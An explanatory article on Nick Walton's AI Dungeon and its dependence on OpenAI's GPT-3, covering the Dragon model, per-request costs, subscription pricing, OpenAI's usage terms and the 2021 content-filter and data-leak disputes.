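# Nick Walton, Latitude and AI Dungeon's dependence on OpenAI's GPT-3

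## From a downloadable model to GPT-3: what Dragon was

AI Dungeon is a text game in which a player types any action and a language model writes what happens next. A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Nick Walton built the first version of the game in 2019 as a student at Brigham Young University (BYU) in Utah. He then founded the company Latitude with his brother Alan to develop it. By the end of August 2020 the game had more than a million monthly active users, according to figures Walton gave for Publishers Weekly's *AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons* (2020).

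In July 2020 Latitude launched a premium version of AI Dungeon called Dragon, which ran on GPT-3, then the newest and largest language model from the San Francisco company OpenAI. Until then the game had run on GPT-2, an older OpenAI model that anyone could download. Latitude never had a copy of GPT-3, so whenever a Dragon player acted, Latitude's software sent text to OpenAI's computers and got text back, for a fee and under OpenAI's rules.

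### A student project on a public model

Walton had the idea at a hackathon in March 2019, as he told John Harris (2020) for *Creating the ever-improvising text adventures of AI Dungeon 2*. He had recently started playing Dungeons & Dragons with his family. A human referee, the dungeon master, can respond to whatever a player proposes, and Walton wanted a program that could do the same. OpenAI had so far published only a small GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model learns in training, and a file of them is in effect the model. Years later, on The NFX Podcast's *How AI Is Rewriting Video Games w/ Nick Walton*, Walton said this version could barely write a coherent sentence. Players picked their next move from a menu the model had written, and the menus were often nonsense. Aaron Reed's history of the game, *2019: A.I. Dungeon*, reprints a session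 in which one option was "You attack me with a slice of bread". A couple of thousand people tried the game.

In November 2019 OpenAI published the full GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that it had at first withheld for fear of misuse. Once the weights were public, anyone could run the model on their own hardware, alter it and share it without paying OpenAI or asking permission. Walton fine-tuned it, which means he trained it further, on 30 megabytes of writing from an online choose-your-own-adventure forum, according to *Here Be Dragons*, an item in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter. He also replaced the menu with an empty text box. The result went online as AI Dungeon 2 on 5 December 2019. *Play AI Dungeon 2* (2019), the release post, credits a BYU research laboratory as sponsor.

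Walton could not afford the graphics processors that such a model needs, so he released the game as a Google Colab notebook, a web page where people can run code on Google's machines for free. But each new session downloaded the five-gigabyte model, and Google charged the laboratory, which hosted the file, about 30 or 40 cents per download.

Walton told Harris that the charges passed $20,000 within a few days. In a longer account to Reed, he said that everyone agreed at $20,000 that something had to be done, the laboratory got ready to pull the plug at $30,000, and the final total was $50,000 in three days. The smaller figure therefore seems to be an earlier total for the same bill. At 30 to 40 cents per download, $50,000 covers about 125,000 to 170,000 downloads, which is plausible for a game that 100,000 people played in its first week, many of them presumably more than once.

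Walton took the game down, but volunteers soon had it running again. Because the model file was public, they could put it on a peer-to-peer network, where players copied it from one another without anyone having to pay Google. People with ordinary computers still couldn't run the game. Alan Walton, Latitude's chief technology officer, said in TechBuzz News' *A Wizard, a Gamer, and a Robot Walk Into A Tavern* that the first version needed at least a GTX 1080 Ti, a graphics card that fewer than one in a hundred desktop users owned. For everyone else, the brothers and a few collaborators built web and phone versions that ran on rented servers. Walton told Harris in January 2020 that the base game would stay free and a premium version would cover the server costs.

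Those servers brought a different kind of cost, for inference, which means running a trained model to produce output. That cost recurs with every request. A conventional game costs its maker little more when someone plays it for another evening. But as Gwern Branwen points out in *Choose-Your-Own-Adventure AI Dungeon Games*, every turn in AI Dungeon is a full-cost call to the model, and the game discards the text afterwards instead of reusing it for other players.

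### GPT-3 behind an API

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers on 11 June 2020 without publishing the weights. It offered a paid API, through which developers sent text to the model on OpenAI's computers and received a continuation. OpenAI (2020) described the interface as "text in, text out". Developers could still have the model fine-tuned on their own examples, but this now took place on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI had several reasons for keeping the weights, including being able to cut off customers who misused the model.

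The service began as a private beta, and most people who wanted to try GPT-3 had to wait. OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications by late September, according to its announcement of a separate licence that let Microsoft use GPT-3 in its own products (OpenAI, 2020). Tom Simonite (2021), in *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker*, reported for WIRED that OpenAI gave Latitude early access and used AI Dungeon in its marketing. In a conversation with one of his investors about five years later, Walton recalled that, as far as he knew, Latitude was for a good while the largest user of inference on OpenAI's service.

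Even if players had had GPT-3's weights, they could not have repeated their rescue of December 2019. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the full GPT-2. Alan Walton told TechBuzz News that no consumer machine could run it and that supporting a single player took a business-grade data-centre cluster.

Models process and generate text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, and providers charge by the token. The context is the text that a model receives with a request. GPT-3 kept no record of a story between requests, so every turn AI Dungeon had to include in the context anything that was to influence the next passage, even if it had sent the same text before.

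### The announcement

Walton introduced Dragon in a Medium post, *AI Dungeon: Dragon Model Upgrade*. Reed dates the launch to June, a month earlier than the usual account. The post describes several weeks of work with OpenAI, during which Latitude collected feedback, fine-tuned the model on AI Dungeon data and ran A/B tests, which compare how different groups of users respond to different versions of a product.

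Walton said on The NFX Podcast that Latitude did not tell players about the switch during the tests, and that they noticed at once. He said the company had essentially just "change[d] a string", a short piece of text in the program. That may fairly describe the first trial, but it leaves out the weeks of tuning mentioned in his own announcement. He told Publishers Weekly that some players in the tests had told Latitude they would pay just to use the new model. Premium subscribers got it, under the name Dragon, for $10 a month. Other players stayed on a smaller model that Latitude called Griffin, which Alex Mitchell, who studies games at the National University of Singapore, identifies as GPT-2. Both were Latitude's product names, not OpenAI's, and the company later used other suppliers' models under the name Dragon.

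In the announcement, Walton made large claims for the new model's coherence, meaning how well a story holds together. His example was one of his own games, a search for a magical "Book of Essence". When his character found the book, he could read whole sections of it, and the game made up a system of magic as he played, with a theory of why it worked. He wrote that most people would struggle to tell whether a human or an AI had written the text. He expected experienced readers to suspect that he had picked the best of ten attempts, and wrote that he particularly liked this sample, "so it may be slightly cherry picked". But he said that such coherence was normal for Dragon and lasted for hundreds of actions.

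His evidence for "the norm" is thin. The post links to the full story, but it is only one story, chosen and steered by the person selling the game, and the post gives no figures from the A/B tests. Janelle Shane, an AI researcher and author, had played the GPT-2 version as a goose in December 2019 and did so again with the new version in July 2020. She told Publishers Weekly that the difference in coherence was "striking" and that the game was now much better at keeping track of her wings and beak. This was an informal test by one player, but she had nothing to sell and tried the same odd premise on both versions.

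### One action, from keyboard to screen

On 2 August 2020, Walton explained on Twitter (as nickwalton00) some of what Latitude did to the text it sent to GPT-3 and the text it got back. Together, his posts and descriptions of the game from the same period show how the game processed a single move.

Suppose a player whose character is in a ruined library types "search for another book". The software first rewrites this as "You search for another book", because the stories are in the second person, then adds it to the end of the story so far. Walton described the rewriting step to Harris in January 2020, when the game ran on GPT-2, and Reed's transcripts show the same conversion.

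Next the software assembles the context. Walton wrote that Dragon used only about the last 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words, which leaves out nearly all of a long adventure. If a character last appeared 2,000 words ago, he is no longer in the request, and the model can't take account of him. Players could partly remedy this, Mitchell writes, by pinning facts or writing notes about the story's world, which the game would add to the model's input every time. But these additions took up room that recent events could have filled. So when Walton advertised stories that stayed coherent for hundreds of actions, he must have meant stories generated from the last few pages plus whatever the game's memory features had carried forward.

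The request then goes to OpenAI, where the fine-tuned model writes its continuation one token at a time. At each step, the model gives every possible token a probability and the system picks one. Latitude had disabled certain tokens so that they could never be picked. Walton explained that this improved performance or made the output safer, but he did not list the tokens.

Models often stop partway through a sentence when they reach a length limit, so Latitude's software cut off any unfinished sentence at the end of the returned text before showing it to the player. The player could then accept the passage, edit it, undo it or ask for another attempt. The text the player kept became part of the story, and the game sent it back to OpenAI with the next move.

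### A poor test of GPT-3

In one situation, Dragon subscribers saw text written by GPT-2 instead of GPT-3. Players could choose a ready-made setting, such as fantasy or mystery, or write their own opening, known as a custom prompt. When they wrote their own, GPT-2 added the first continuation before they took any action, and GPT-3 took over from the next turn.

Walton wrote that Latitude did this to prevent "backdoor access to the OpenAI API". A custom prompt could be any text, such as an exam question or the first line of an advertisement. If GPT-3 had continued it directly, anyone with a subscription could have used the game as a cheap substitute for the API, without OpenAI having approved the person or the purpose.

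The measure blocked only the most direct route. In *GPT-3*, a web page from 31 July 2020, a user still waiting for API access explained how to use the model in the meantime by joining AI Dungeon and turning on Dragon in the settings. The user then asked questions about ceramics and art by having a character say them in the story. By Walton's description, GPT-3 handled ordinary turns like these.

Walton posted because many people were using the game this way to find out what GPT-3 could do. He called AI Dungeon a great example of an application but "a poor test of GPT-3's abilities in general". The clearest reason was that GPT-2 produced the opening, so someone who typed in a puzzle and judged the first reply was judging the wrong model. Later replies were affected by Latitude's fine-tuning on text adventures, which pulled answers towards adventure stories, and by settings chosen to suit the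 game. The short context and disabled tokens could also change an answer. A person who saw Dragon fail could not tell whether GPT-3 or Latitude's additions had caused the failure. Successes were somewhat better evidence, because GPT-3 had to be capable of producing the text, though fine-tuning and repeated attempts could make it look more capable than it was.

One annoyed subscriber replied that Walton had written a whole blog post about using GPT-3 in Dragon, and added, "I bought the premium version specifically to get GPT-3." The subscriber asked where Latitude had previously disclosed the exception. Walton answered that GPT-2 wrote only an extremely small number of outputs and that "basically the entire game runs on GPT-3", but he did not say where the exception had been disclosed. His defence is reasonable for someone playing a long adventure, since one passage in hundreds came from the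 older model. It is much weaker for a customer who had subscribed to test GPT-3 on custom prompts, because GPT-2 wrote the first reply to each one.

Another user suggested saying so explicitly in the game, because he was seeing more GPT-3 demonstrations made with AI Dungeon than with the official API. Walton agreed and said he would add a notice to reduce the confusion.

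## What each request cost and who paid for it

A Dragon subscriber paid $10 a month no matter how much they played, while Latitude's inference costs rose with every action. Latitude therefore profited most from subscribers who rarely played and could lose money on those who played every day.

Latitude also set the fee before OpenAI's list prices took effect. The subscription went on sale in July 2020, and developers in OpenAI's private beta paid nothing until 1 October. Latitude may have had separate terms, because it was already selling a product that ran on the model.

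Latitude limited Dragon to paying members because the model was "extremely expensive to run" and memberships had to cover the cost, according to Latitude's *Why is the Dragon model only available to Premium users?* (2023).

### The list price of one action

Before the free period ended, Gwern Branwen posted OpenAI's planned prices on Reddit, and The Next Web (2020) reported them. A $100 monthly plan included two million tokens, and each additional thousand cost 8 cents. A $400 monthly plan included ten million tokens, and each additional thousand cost 6 cents. Bigger customers had to ask OpenAI for a price. Jay Alammar, a machine-learning instructor, commented that OpenAI's lead gave it some freedom in setting prices, though he expected cheaper competitors eventually. A company that builds on such a service depends on the prices its supplier sets.

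Synced's *Is OpenAI's GPT-3 API Beta Pricing Too Rich for Researchers?* pointed out that the allowances covered both the text a customer sent and the text it got back. This rule was costly for AI Dungeon, which sent about 1,000 tokens of story with every Dragon action. A reply of two or three sentences added perhaps 50 more.

On the $400 plan, tokens within the allowance work out at 4 cents per thousand, so one such action costs 4.2 cents, or 6.3 cents beyond the allowance. A $10 subscription covers about 240 actions at the lower rate and 160 at the higher one, leaving nothing for salaries, other servers or free players. About 95 percent of the charge is for text the game sends to the model, most of which the player has already read. If a player asks for another reply, the cost of that turn doubles because the game has to send the context again.

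*Choose-Your-Own-Adventure AI Dungeon Games*, Branwen's 2021 essay, cites a report on a leak of the game's database, which held one billion actions in 50 million adventures, or 20 actions per adventure. (The essay gives the average as about 200, apparently because of a division error.) At list prices, an average adventure on Dragon would have cost Latitude roughly a dollar, so $10 would have paid for 160 to 240 actions, or eight to twelve adventures.

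But the average probably includes many people who typed a few lines and left. According to the same essay, highly active players could run up scores of dollars a month in API charges. At the rates above, $60 a month covers only 30 to 50 actions a day, which an enthusiast could reach in an evening.

Other developers also found the bill hard to predict. Murat Ayfer ran PhilosopherAI.com, where GPT-3 wrote philosophical arguments. In a comment that Synced quoted, he estimated that the site had used 400 million tokens in two or three weeks, at about 1,000 tokens per output, and that he would owe at least $4,000 a month. On the $400 plan, 400 million tokens would have cost about $23,800. His figure would require a price of one cent per thousand tokens, far below any published price.

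### What Latitude said it spent

In a March 2023 CNBC article reposted by Newsio, Walton estimated that at the peak in 2021 Latitude spent nearly $200,000 a month on OpenAI's models and Amazon Web Services, which rents out computers. "We joked that we had human employees and we had AI employees," he said, adding that the company spent about as much on each. The article does not break down the total by supplier, so OpenAI's share is unclear.

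To bring in $200,000 a month from $10 subscriptions, Latitude would have needed 20,000 subscribers, or about 2 percent of the million monthly users it had in August 2020. The article gives no subscriber count. According to Publishers Weekly, Latitude had raised $750,000 from investors before the pandemic, which would have lasted less than four months at that rate.

Walton told CNBC that content marketers were using the game to write promotional copy, which his team had never foreseen and which added to the bill. He did not say how many marketers there were or what they cost. They probably came for the lower price and easier access. OpenAI's cheapest paid plan was $100 a month, and developers had to wait for access, while anyone could subscribe to Dragon for $10. At that flat fee, Latitude would have lost money on a marketer who generated text all day.

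A Latitude spokesperson told CNBC that each call cost about half a cent, on "a couple million requests per day". At that rate, two million calls would cost $10,000 a day, or about $300,000 a month. That is about 50% more than Walton's figure, even though his also included payments to Amazon.

Rounding could account for this gap. If the true numbers were 1.5 million calls a day at 0.4 cents each, the bill would be $180,000 a month, and a spokesperson could still fairly describe them as a couple of million calls at half a cent. The two people may also have been describing different months. The leaked database gives some support to the number of requests, because a billion actions between December 2019 and the spring of 2021 averages about two million a day.

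Half a cent per call is about an eighth of 4.2 cents, the lowest list price for a full-length Dragon action. At 4.2 cents each, two million daily requests would have cost Latitude about $2.5 million a month. So either most calls went to something cheaper than the largest GPT-3, or Latitude paid much less than the list price, or both. The sources do not settle this, so what follows is inference.

OpenAI also sold smaller versions of GPT-3. Curie, the second-largest version, cost 0.6 cents per thousand tokens before September 2022, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI cuts prices for GPT-3 by two thirds* (2022). At that price, a 1,050-token request would have cost 0.63 cents, close to the spokesperson's figure. The average may also have included free players' requests to Griffin, some of which ran on servers that Latitude rented. Even if all other requests had cost nothing, at most about one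 request in eight could have been a Dragon action at 4.2 cents.

Latitude probably also negotiated its price. At two million requests of this length a day, it would have used up the ten million tokens of the $400 plan in about seven minutes, so it must have been among the customers who had to ask for a price. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote when the price list came out that OpenAI seemed "willing to work out deals", though he was commenting on the list in general, not on Latitude.

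Walton had made a similar comparison with salaries in July 2022. PC Gamer's *This is the most demanding PC game in terms of GPU power* (2022) reports that he said the company at one point spent almost as much on running the machines as on payroll for its team of 16. This agrees with what he later told CNBC, though both statements come from him. It also fits the lower estimate of the bill better. A bill of $200,000 a month works out to $150,000 a year per team member, a plausible cost for staff at a software company, while $300,000 a month works out to $225,000, which seems high for a small startup in Utah. This is only a rough check, since the team may have been a different size in 2021. Latitude bought computing as a service, so electricity was only one part of what its suppliers charged for, although the magazine treats the expense as a matter of energy.

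In the same interview, Walton said running the game's largest model would take a cluster of eight or 16 high-end graphics processors. PC Gamer put the price of a machine with eight at around $150,000. By July 2022 Dragon ran on a model from the Israeli company AI21 Labs, so he was describing that model's requirements rather than GPT-3's, although the two were almost the same size.

Latitude could not run GPT-3 on its own hardware, because OpenAI did not release the weights. The hardware price looks modest beside a monthly bill of $200,000, but one machine would presumably not have been enough. Two million requests a day is an average of 23 every second, with more at busy times, and Latitude ran several other models alongside the largest one.

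### Energy, advertisements and a one-time purchase

Free players also cost Latitude money but paid no subscription fees. Latitude first looked for cheaper servers. In a customer story called *AI Dungeon*, the cloud company CoreWeave quotes Walton as saying that Latitude had struggled for months to meet demand "at mega-cloud prices" and that the savings from moving to CoreWeave allowed it to keep the free version. CoreWeave says computing costs fell by 76 percent, but this figure comes from its own advertising and is given without dollar amounts. It also covers only rented servers, which Latitude paid for separately from OpenAI's per-token charges.

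Latitude also rationed free play by giving players energy that ran down as they used the AI and that they could refill by watching ads. One App Store reviewer had asked for ads instead of charges, then found them "a pain" when one appeared at every fifth or sixth tap. The reviewer preferred a later update that let players watch several in a row to build up energy.

By July 2022, one advertisement restored ten actions, such as undoing a passage or requesting a new one, according to PC Gamer's *This D&D inspired game's AI image generator is now free for all*. At the spokesperson's figure of half a cent per call, ten new passages would cost 5 cents, so an advertisement would have to earn that much to cover them. Latitude's costs were probably lower by then, but the calculation shows why it would limit retries in particular.

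Later that month the game went on sale on Steam, an online shop for computer games, for a single payment of $30, which bought what Latitude called the Traveler tier. Latitude's *About Steam & the Traveler tier* (2024) describes it as the first time players could use Griffin without limits from energy or advertisements. A single payment was an even riskier way to pay for inference than a subscription, because the buyer could go on generating text for years.

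The arrangement lasted less than five months. In December 2022 Latitude dropped the advertisements, gave everyone unlimited actions and made the Steam version free, as PC Gamer's *Wreak havoc with this completely free D&D inspired AI story generator* reported. Latitude said it had cut the cost of running its models enough to let all free players use Griffin without limits. People who had paid $30 for unlimited use received faster replies, more context and two free months of a subscription plan as compensation. Latitude then sold the Traveler benefits as a $10 extra until September 2023.

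### Cheaper tokens and more expensive memberships

OpenAI cut its prices steeply, but only after Latitude had moved most of its traffic elsewhere and brought its monthly bill below $100,000. On 1 September 2022 OpenAI lowered the price of its largest GPT-3 model from 6 cents to 2 cents per thousand tokens. The Decoder notes that the cut excluded fine-tuned models. Latitude had fine-tuned Dragon on adventure stories, so the cut might not have helped it even if it had stayed with OpenAI. In early 2023 OpenAI announced a price of 0.2 cents for roughly 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words of output.

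| OpenAI's price | Per 1,000 tokens | One action of 1,050 tokens | Actions covered by $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020, $400 plan | 4 to 6 cents | 4.2 to 6.3 cents | about 160 to 240 |
| September 2022, largest GPT-3 | 2 cents | 2.1 cents | about 480 |
| Early 2023 | 0.2 cents | 0.21 cents | about 4,800 |

The last row assumes that OpenAI charged the same for input as for output. If so, the cost of an action fell by a factor of 20 to 30 in two and a half years. A Latitude spokesperson told CNBC that this was "a huge change" and that the company would keep evaluating all models.

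Memberships did not get cheaper. The $10 plan of 2020 gave way to several tiers, and in 2023 the App Store listing for *AI Dungeon* showed Adventurer at $9.99 a month, Champion at $14.99, Legend at $29.99 and Mythic at $49.99. Latitude has since dropped the $9.99 plan and added one at $99.99. Latitude's *Memberships & Benefits* gives the current prices:

| Membership | Price per month | Maximum context | Credits per month | Stored memories |
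|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanderer | Free | 4,000 tokens | 0 | 25 |
| Journey | $14.99 | 8,000 tokens | 760 | 100 |
| Legend | $29.99 | 16,000 tokens | 1,650 | 200 |
| Mythic | $49.99 | 32,000 tokens | 2,750 | 400 |
| Ultimate | $99.99 | 32,000 tokens | 5,200 | 800 |

Paying members also get a wider choice of text and image models, and discounts if they subscribe for six or twelve months. Players can spend credits on images or extra context.

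The higher tiers mainly sell context, which was also the main cost of a Dragon action in 2020. A free player today can have four times as much context as a Dragon subscriber had then, and a Mythic member can have 32 times as much. A request that fills a 32,000-token context uses about 30 times as many tokens as the 1,050-token request above, so if token prices fell by a factor of 30, an action of that length would cost about the same as the earlier one. Branwen predicted in *Choose-Your-Own-Adventure AI Dungeon Games* that players might respond to cheaper models by demanding more from them.

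The maximum applies only to some models. According to a 2024 version of Latitude's *Memberships & Benefits*, a Mythic member paying $49.99 got 32,000 tokens of context with Mixtral, a model with public weights, but only 1,000 with OpenAI's more expensive GPT-4o. That basic allowance was no larger than Dragon's had been in 2020.

Members who wanted more context could spend one credit per action for a set additional amount. The App Store sold 1,200 credits for $9.99, or about 0.8 cents each. This was in effect a charge per request on top of the flat fee, and it shifted part of the cost of long contexts to the players who used them.

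Latitude's *About Shadow Tiers* (2024) says that many players had asked for a way to play without worrying about credits. For them Latitude created additional subscriptions, the Shadow Tiers, which include its most expensive models at high context and are sold only through its website and only by the month. Latitude promised unlimited use of the models included in its ordinary plans, but its *What does excessive usage mean?* (2024) says the company may restrict or ban accounts with unusually heavy activity, particularly if it suspects that a program is playing.

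## The terms OpenAI set for applications built on GPT-3

Latitude depended on OpenAI's permission as well as its prices, and OpenAI could refuse to serve it even if it always paid its bills. Every Dragon request ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could decide which products used GPT-3 and what their users could write with it.

### Approval before launch

When OpenAI announced the API on 11 June 2020, it said it would end access for "obviously harmful use-cases" such as harassment, spam, radicalization and astroturfing (faking grassroots support). It also said it was starting with a private beta because it could not anticipate everything people might do with the technology.

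The questions and answers under the announcement, in a version dated 18 September 2020, two months after Dragon's launch, describe the terms in much more detail. OpenAI did not mark what it changed that day, so some of these terms may already have applied in July. OpenAI limited the API to customers and uses it had approved, and an application had to pass a production review before going live. Reviewers asked whether OpenAI currently supported that kind of use, how open-ended and risky the application was, how the developer planned to deal with misuse, and who the end users were.

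The September version also gave broader grounds for termination, including any use that caused, or was meant to cause, physical, emotional or psychological harm, and any application with "insufficient guardrails to limit misuse by end users". Under the last clause, a developer with no harmful purpose could lose access because of what its customers did.

OpenAI defined an open-ended application as one that lets people generate large amounts of text, to their own specification and with almost no effort, from arbitrary prompts. It considered such products "especially susceptible to misuse". AI Dungeon fit the definition closely. Players could type anything, and the $10 fee for Dragon stayed the same however much text they generated.

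OpenAI let the game go ahead anyway, possibly because the two companies were already working together. Walton told Justin Grammens, host of the podcast *Conversations on Applied AI*, in 2020 that before OpenAI launched the API, the companies had discussed what the game would need, and that Latitude was one of the API's earliest testers. It is unclear whether AI Dungeon ever went through a formal production review.

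The game may also have looked harmless. Walton told Grammens that GPT-3 often wrote things that sounded right but weren't, and that it suited entertainment because nobody minds if a game puts Germany in South America. Disinformation had been one of OpenAI's main concerns about GPT-2, and a reviewer looking for false claims that readers might believe would have had little reason to worry about a fantasy adventure.

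### AI Dungeon and the seven constraints

OpenAI listed seven constraints that could make products like this safer, though it did not require every developer to adopt all of them.

The list starts with keeping a human in the loop to check the model's output. AI Dungeon did this in a sense, because the player read every passage and could edit or undo it. This kind of check works well against nonsense but does nothing to stop misuse, because the person checking the text is the one who asked for it.

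Restrictions on who could use the product were weak too. Dragon required a subscription, but anyone could buy one. Free players had Griffin. Mitchell identifies it as GPT-2, but Walton described it to Grammens as something between GPT-2 and GPT-3. If Griffin was one of OpenAI's smaller GPT-3 models, people could reach the API through the game without paying.

OpenAI also suggested processing the text after the model had written it. Latitude's software cut off unfinished sentences, but only to make the text read better. Latitude disabled some tokens partly for safety, though blocking a few tokens can't do much about a story written in ordinary words.

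AI Dungeon had a safe mode, on by default, that was supposed to keep stories suitable for a general audience. Players could turn it off. When a reporter for Utah Business did so, a story about a princess rescuing her kingdom soon became sexually graphic. OpenAI required most customers to use its own content filters, but Simonite reported that it had not required this of Latitude.

Limits on length hardly constrained players. Dragon read about 1,000 tokens at a time and replied with a few sentences, but players could get a story of any length by taking more turns. Stricter limits might not have helped. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) explains that OpenAI capped output because it feared long misleading articles, then found in a pilot study that the caps had little effect on policy violations.

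OpenAI also recommended active monitoring, but according to Simonite, it was only in spring 2021 that a new monitoring system found sexual content involving minors in AI Dungeon.

The last constraint limited the topics a product could cover. Latitude's fine-tuning made the text more like adventure stories, and GPT-2 wrote the first reply to a custom prompt, which was meant to discourage back-door use of the API. Neither measure excluded any subject, and Walton told Grammens that the game did "any type of story".

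He was also reluctant to restrict what players did. He told Utah Business in February 2021 that developers of a conventional game start with nothing and program each possibility, whereas with AI they start with everything possible and have to work out how to add constraints. He said Latitude had not expected so much pornographic content and was looking for ways to constrain the model. However, he wanted to "give users the ability to avoid types of content they don't want", and did not intend to police their stories. This would help players who came across something unpleasant by accident, but would not stop those who deliberately sought material that OpenAI would not accept.

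### April 2021

The two companies gave different accounts of how the dispute began. Simonite reported that OpenAI discovered through its new monitoring system that some players were getting the game to write sexual content involving minors, and asked Latitude to act immediately. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that some moderation decisions are hard but this one was not, and that such content was "not the future for AI that any of us want".

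Latitude gave a different account in *OpenAI and Filters*, a 2023 help page for AI Dungeon. It wrote that in early 2021 it had noticed such content in players' published stories and had itself approached OpenAI, which then changed its content policy to prohibit it. The two companies may have found the problem separately, since Latitude could look at published stories while OpenAI received the requests.

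It is less clear whether the rule was new. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) lists no change between 12 March and 4 August 2021, and OpenAI did not add a section of content guidelines until that November. But OpenAI could have given Latitude unpublished instructions. Either way, Latitude said in April that the content already violated its own policies.

Latitude wrote that it had to choose between building its own filter in a very short time and adopting OpenAI's, which did not allow sex or the fantasy violence common in adventure games. "The risk of getting shut down was real," it added. Latitude built its own filter and began testing it on 26 April without telling players.

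The filter worked badly. Utah Business reported that mentioning an eight-year-old laptop could trigger it. In Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, a player said it had flagged a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle just after a swear word. In another story, the same player could not have a mother hug her children goodbye. Other players posted examples of prohibited content that the filter had missed. Walton told Vice that the false positives were mistakes and that Latitude was working on them.

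Players objected even more strongly to people reading their private stories. Latitude said that a reviewer who found a flag justified might also read that player's other stories. Walton said that human moderators looked only at the "very few cases" that broke the rules. But a security researcher who had gained access to the game's stored text estimated that about a third of its stories were sexually explicit, so many players had private material to protect even if they had broken no rule. One player, who had used the game to deal with being sexually assaulted as a child, compared the change to learning that there had been a hidden camera in the bedroom all along.

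Others accepted the ban but expected Latitude to extend it to more subjects. Within three weeks, the game's rating on Google's app store, once as high as 4.8, had fallen to 2.6.

Latitude banned some players for text they had not written. It later acknowledged in *OpenAI and Filters* that its fine-tuning data had contained unsafe material. It removed the material and trained a new model, then found that OpenAI's base model had the same problem. The game could therefore produce prohibited text that players had not asked for, and the first version of the filter banned people automatically.

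Latitude also lost its exemption from OpenAI's filter, which now stopped players from continuing when their input triggered it. In mid-August, Latitude announced a compromise, quoted in Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, in which requests that triggered the filter would go to Latitude's own models. The story could then continue, though more slowly. Latitude also stopped reviewing players' private stories that month, and wrote that it had reviewed them because OpenAI required it.

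### Was an API safer?

OpenAI gave three reasons for offering an API instead of publishing GPT-3's weights. The API brought in money, and few organizations could run such a large model themselves. The third reason was safety, and the argument went like this:

1. It is hard to predict what people will do with a model once they have it.
2. A provider can restrict or end access through an API if a harmful use appears, whereas nobody can recall weights after their release.
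3. It is therefore safer to start with an API and widen access over time.

OpenAI put the conclusion cautiously, writing that this approach "feels inherently safer".

AI Dungeon partly supports the premise that uses are hard to predict. Walton had not expected so much sexual content. OpenAI wrote in its 2022 account that it had first designed its rules and detection around risks such as political disinformation, then had to deal with promotions for dubious medical products and people role-playing racist fantasies. But this difficulty only partly excuses the lack of foresight, because the game had been public for seven months before Dragon appeared and it invited people to type anything they liked. Some were bound to write sexual stories, even if it was hard to foresee how many.

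The game's history supports the premise about control more clearly. OpenAI could not have stopped the players who revived the GPT-2 version in 2019. In 2021, Latitude risked losing access to GPT-3, and the company changed the game for all players.

But the conclusion also holds only if the provider notices misuse in time and responds to it sensibly, a condition OpenAI did not spell out. Dragon had been on sale for about nine months when Latitude introduced its filter. An API lets a provider inspect how people use its model, but only if the provider builds the tools to do so and uses them. OpenAI admitted in 2022 that it had been slower to deal with some kinds of misuse for which it had no clear policy. It also wrote that it had first treated GPT-3 as an internal research project and had not filtered toxic text from the training data as aggressively as it might have. This is consistent with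 Latitude's complaint about the base model.

OpenAI also controlled only its own model. Under the August compromise, Latitude used its own models to answer requests that OpenAI's filter had rejected. That was reasonable when the filter had blocked a harmless story, or one that broke OpenAI's rules but not Latitude's. But if the request was for prohibited content, blocking it depended on Latitude's safeguards.

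Inspecting players' text created another risk. On 27 May 2021 Latitude learned that someone had posted about 100 excerpts from players' stories on the message board 4chan. According to AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident*, OpenAI traced them to a contractor at Taskup, a company that OpenAI's data-labelling supplier was using. The contractor was labelling text to help OpenAI get better at detecting sexual content involving children. Latitude wrote that OpenAI had shared the game's data without its knowledge or permission. It delayed telling players, partly on its lawyers' advice and partly because OpenAI insisted on approving its communications and took longer than Latitude wanted. This is Latitude's account of its former supplier, but sending stories to another company clearly carries a risk that people can avoid by running a model on their own computers.

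It is fair to say that OpenAI's control worked but came late, and that Latitude and its players bore much of the resulting harm. OpenAI found a serious problem in a live product and made the developer act, but the deadline made the harm worse. If OpenAI had required a filter when Dragon launched, Latitude could have tested it before players had spent months writing private stories under looser rules. Latitude was also responsible for some of the damage, since it chose to start the test without warning anyone.

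### From approval to monitoring

On 18 November 2021, OpenAI removed the API waitlist for developers in supported countries and published a stricter list of prohibited content. The list included adult content because OpenAI's system could not yet "reliably discern harmful from acceptable use" (OpenAI, 2021). Based on the security researcher's estimate, the ban would have covered about a third of AI Dungeon's stories. The ban mattered less to Latitude once another company had become its main supplier.

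In October 2022, OpenAI stopped requiring developers to wait for approval before launch, and that November it stopped requiring them to register their applications, according to the changelog in its *Usage policies*. It said it would look for violations through automated and manual monitoring instead. OpenAI has also said that it found the problem in AI Dungeon through monitoring.

The terms in force since 20 November 2026 require approval for services that give other people direct access to OpenAI's models. An application that only uses a model for its own features does not need this approval. A game like AI Dungeon would presumably count as an application, but the distinction can be unclear, since some people used its Dragon model as a cheap way to test GPT-3.

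The current policy has no general ban on adult content, but it prohibits sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content, exposing minors to sexual material, and sexualizing anyone under 18. The last rule also covers fiction, as OpenAI made clear in *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025). If a developer's users try to generate child sexual abuse material, OpenAI notifies the developer and gives it a chance to ban them. It cuts off developers who fail to deal with a persistent pattern of such attempts.

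OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* tells developers that they are responsible for their users' compliance. It advises planning safeguards from the start, because they are difficult to add to a complex product later. It also recommends sending a safety identifier with each request. This code represents one user without revealing who they are, and it reduces the risk that one person's misuse will disrupt access for the developer's whole organization.

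OpenAI can already block individual users this way, although it currently does so for suspicious biology or chemistry requests. Organizations that repeatedly send high-risk requests get a warning and usually have seven days before they lose access to the model.

OpenAI's *Safety best practices* still recommends much of the 2020 list, including filtering, human review and user registration. It also still recommends limiting output length, despite the disappointing pilot study, and notes that menus can be safer than open text boxes. Walton had replaced AI Dungeon's menu with an open text box in 2019.

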